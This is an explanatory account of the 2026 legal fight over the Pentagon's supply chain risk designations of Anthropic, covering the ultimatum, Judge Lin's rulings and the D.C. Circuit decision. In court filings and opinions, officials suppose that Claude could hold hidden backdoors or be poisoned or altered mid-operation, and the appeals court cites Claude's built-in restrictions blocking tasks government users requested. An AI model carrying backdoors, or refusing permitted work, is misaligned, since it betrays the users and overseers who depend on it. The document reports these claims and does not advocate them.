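By mid-February the Pentagon was reviewing its partnership with Anthropic, and unnamed officials were threatening to end it. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei on February 24. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply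 what national defense needs.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. A supplier can be both, and Michael was partly complaining that the military depended on a company he distrusted. But it would be strange to force a company to keep supplying software you thought it might sabotage.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

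At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered work unrelated to defense.

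The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day. The Treasury and the State Department soon cut ties, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. The company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

The paperwork followed Hegseth's post. The Michael memo came one business day later, on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

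Michael could perhaps have believed both things. If the danger lay in the contract terms, better terms would have removed it. But he also warned in his memo of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a product "controlled by a hostile party", and no contract clause would fix those. The talks seem to have ended that day. According to the government's index of its evidence, the news site The Information published an internal message the same day in which Amodei called OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater". The designation had been signed the day before, so the message cannot explain it, though it may have hurt the talks.

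### Why there were two cases

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two suits on March 9 (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). The laws look similar, but Congress worded them differently and sent challenges under each to a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
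| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Exclusion lawful, September 25 |

The first law came from a concern in 2010 that global technology supply chains left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which agencies outside the Pentagon can also use. Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

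Both laws require a written finding that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The 2018 law also normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the government acts, but an agency head can postpone both for "an urgent national security interest", as Hegseth did.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under the first law while the case continued. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found that Anthropic would probably win on three separate grounds: retaliation for speech, denial of due process and violation of the law on how agencies make decisions.

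Her final ruling of August 27 confirmed all three. On retaliation, the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Michael's memo complained about its conduct in the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while giving the company security clearances and praise. Nobody in the record called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

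On due process, Lin found that the government gave Anthropic no chance to answer the case against it before acting. An answer might have mattered, because the main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, which the company has no means of doing. Michael repeated this concern in a sworn declaration of March 17, but in his next one, a week later, he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

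Lin also held that the Pentagon had misread the law. She took it to be about covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government did not defend Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it.

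The government cited the Palantir inquiry as one reason to fear sabotage. Lin treated it as "a single incident" in which an employee questioned one use of Claude and did nothing more. She wrote that the government had not explained the "inferential leap" from that question, and from Anthropic's open insistence on its terms, to the idea that the company would poison its models. She added that asking probing questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

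Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had not acted on his directive or had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier through ordinary contracting.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, while fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google. His objection is a good one when applied to Claude's use in military systems, but it does little to justify banning Claude from the Treasury.

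### The appeals court in Washington

The Pentagon won an early ruling in the Washington case on April 8, when three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

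At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." Whitford (2026) reported that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. The opinion starts from Anthropic's own description of how it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a document of principles and values. According to the opinion, these built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than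 one occasion". The later dispute over an overseas military operation left the Pentagon unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

Much depends on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so a judge could take it to mean something similarly underhanded. The majority read it more broadly, so the law can apply to a supplier that openly shapes a product according to its own values, even without proof of malice. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that the law's legislative history shows Congress had other threats in mind.

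On the broader reading, Anthropic's inability to change a deployed model does not help its case much, because it could still build new limits into the next one. Its better answer is that the Pentagon tests each new model itself. Lin found that answer convincing, at least when the government offered no evidence that the tests would miss anything.

The judges in Washington gave the inquiry more weight than Lin did because they were considering a different question. Lin considered whether it suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage, while the majority in Washington considered whether the Pentagon could rely on Claude. Even an innocent question from a supplier can make a customer doubt that it can rely on the product. Still, the dispute is somewhat weak grounds for that doubt, because the majority described a disagreement about what the contract allowed, which is not direct evidence of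 what the model would refuse to do.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had told the company promptly about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to respond. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

Henderson dissented. One summary of the D.C. Circuit case says she argued that Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but "did" must be a slip for "did not", since the majority ruled for the Pentagon on that point.

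### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Lin struck down Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under the first law. The appeals court upheld only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals of Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Their readings of the two statutes are also compatible. Anthropic can be a "person" that might "manipulate" a product without being "an adversary" that might "subvert" a system. The due process rulings are harder to reconcile, but the 2018 law expressly allows late notice in urgent cases, and Anthropic was able to ask the Pentagon to reconsider and received an answer in June.

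The courts disagreed mainly about motive. Lin found that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The angry posts of February 27 were among the actions Lin was judging. But according to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from the Michael memo, which Lin thought was written to justify a decision Hegseth had already made.

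Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. They do not let the government enforce Trump's ban across every agency or stop defense contractors from using Claude for unrelated business.

### How much did the Palantir inquiry matter?

Michael's memo lists the inquiry last, after the contract terms, the supposed "approval role" and the hostility in the press, and presents it only as making that hostility worse. But because the memo describes a rising danger, the last item could also be the one that finally prompted action, which would fit Michael's "trigger point" remark to Pirate Wires. The order isn't simply chronological, since the exchange with Palantir took place soon after the January raid, before most of the press coverage that Michael listed ahead of it.

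The ultimatum is better evidence. Hegseth knew about the inquiry by February 24 and raised it with Amodei, but he demanded a contract clause. He did not ask Anthropic to discipline anyone or promise to stop asking questions. If Amodei had accepted the clause, the ban would very probably not have followed, even with the inquiry. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned Venezuela or Palantir on February 27, although the episode may have contributed to Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. In their April order, all three appeals judges, including Henderson, described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

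However, government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have saved the company. It looks more like an argument the lawyers needed for court, because Hegseth had offered in February to spare the company if it accepted the clause.

Anthropic's public statements probably affected how harsh the ban was more than whether there was one. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, though after weeks of press coverage and a long essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal of the clause explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier. The anger in the posts, rather than the refusal, explains why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

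The inquiry was most likely a secondary cause, which deepened Michael's distrust and made an abstract argument about control feel urgent. It later became more useful to the Pentagon in court, where it was the closest the government came to a real military argument.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that it conflicts with Lin's ruling. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had backed Anthropic, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of new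 uncertainty for contractors.

The petition still appears to be pending. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thinks this one is likely. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. Her August judgment has probably made the appeal moot. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed that judgment.

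It is also unclear whether the Pentagon still uses Claude. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports that the administration was obeying Lin's injunction and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. During the summer, government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, but that does not show that Claude was removed, particularly after months of injunctions.

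The administration has sent mixed signals about the company. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying it. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made comments about Anthropic that seemed to conflict with the blacklist, and a day later Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Lin had struck down one of the two designations a week earlier, so Michael's statement was true only of the other. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.
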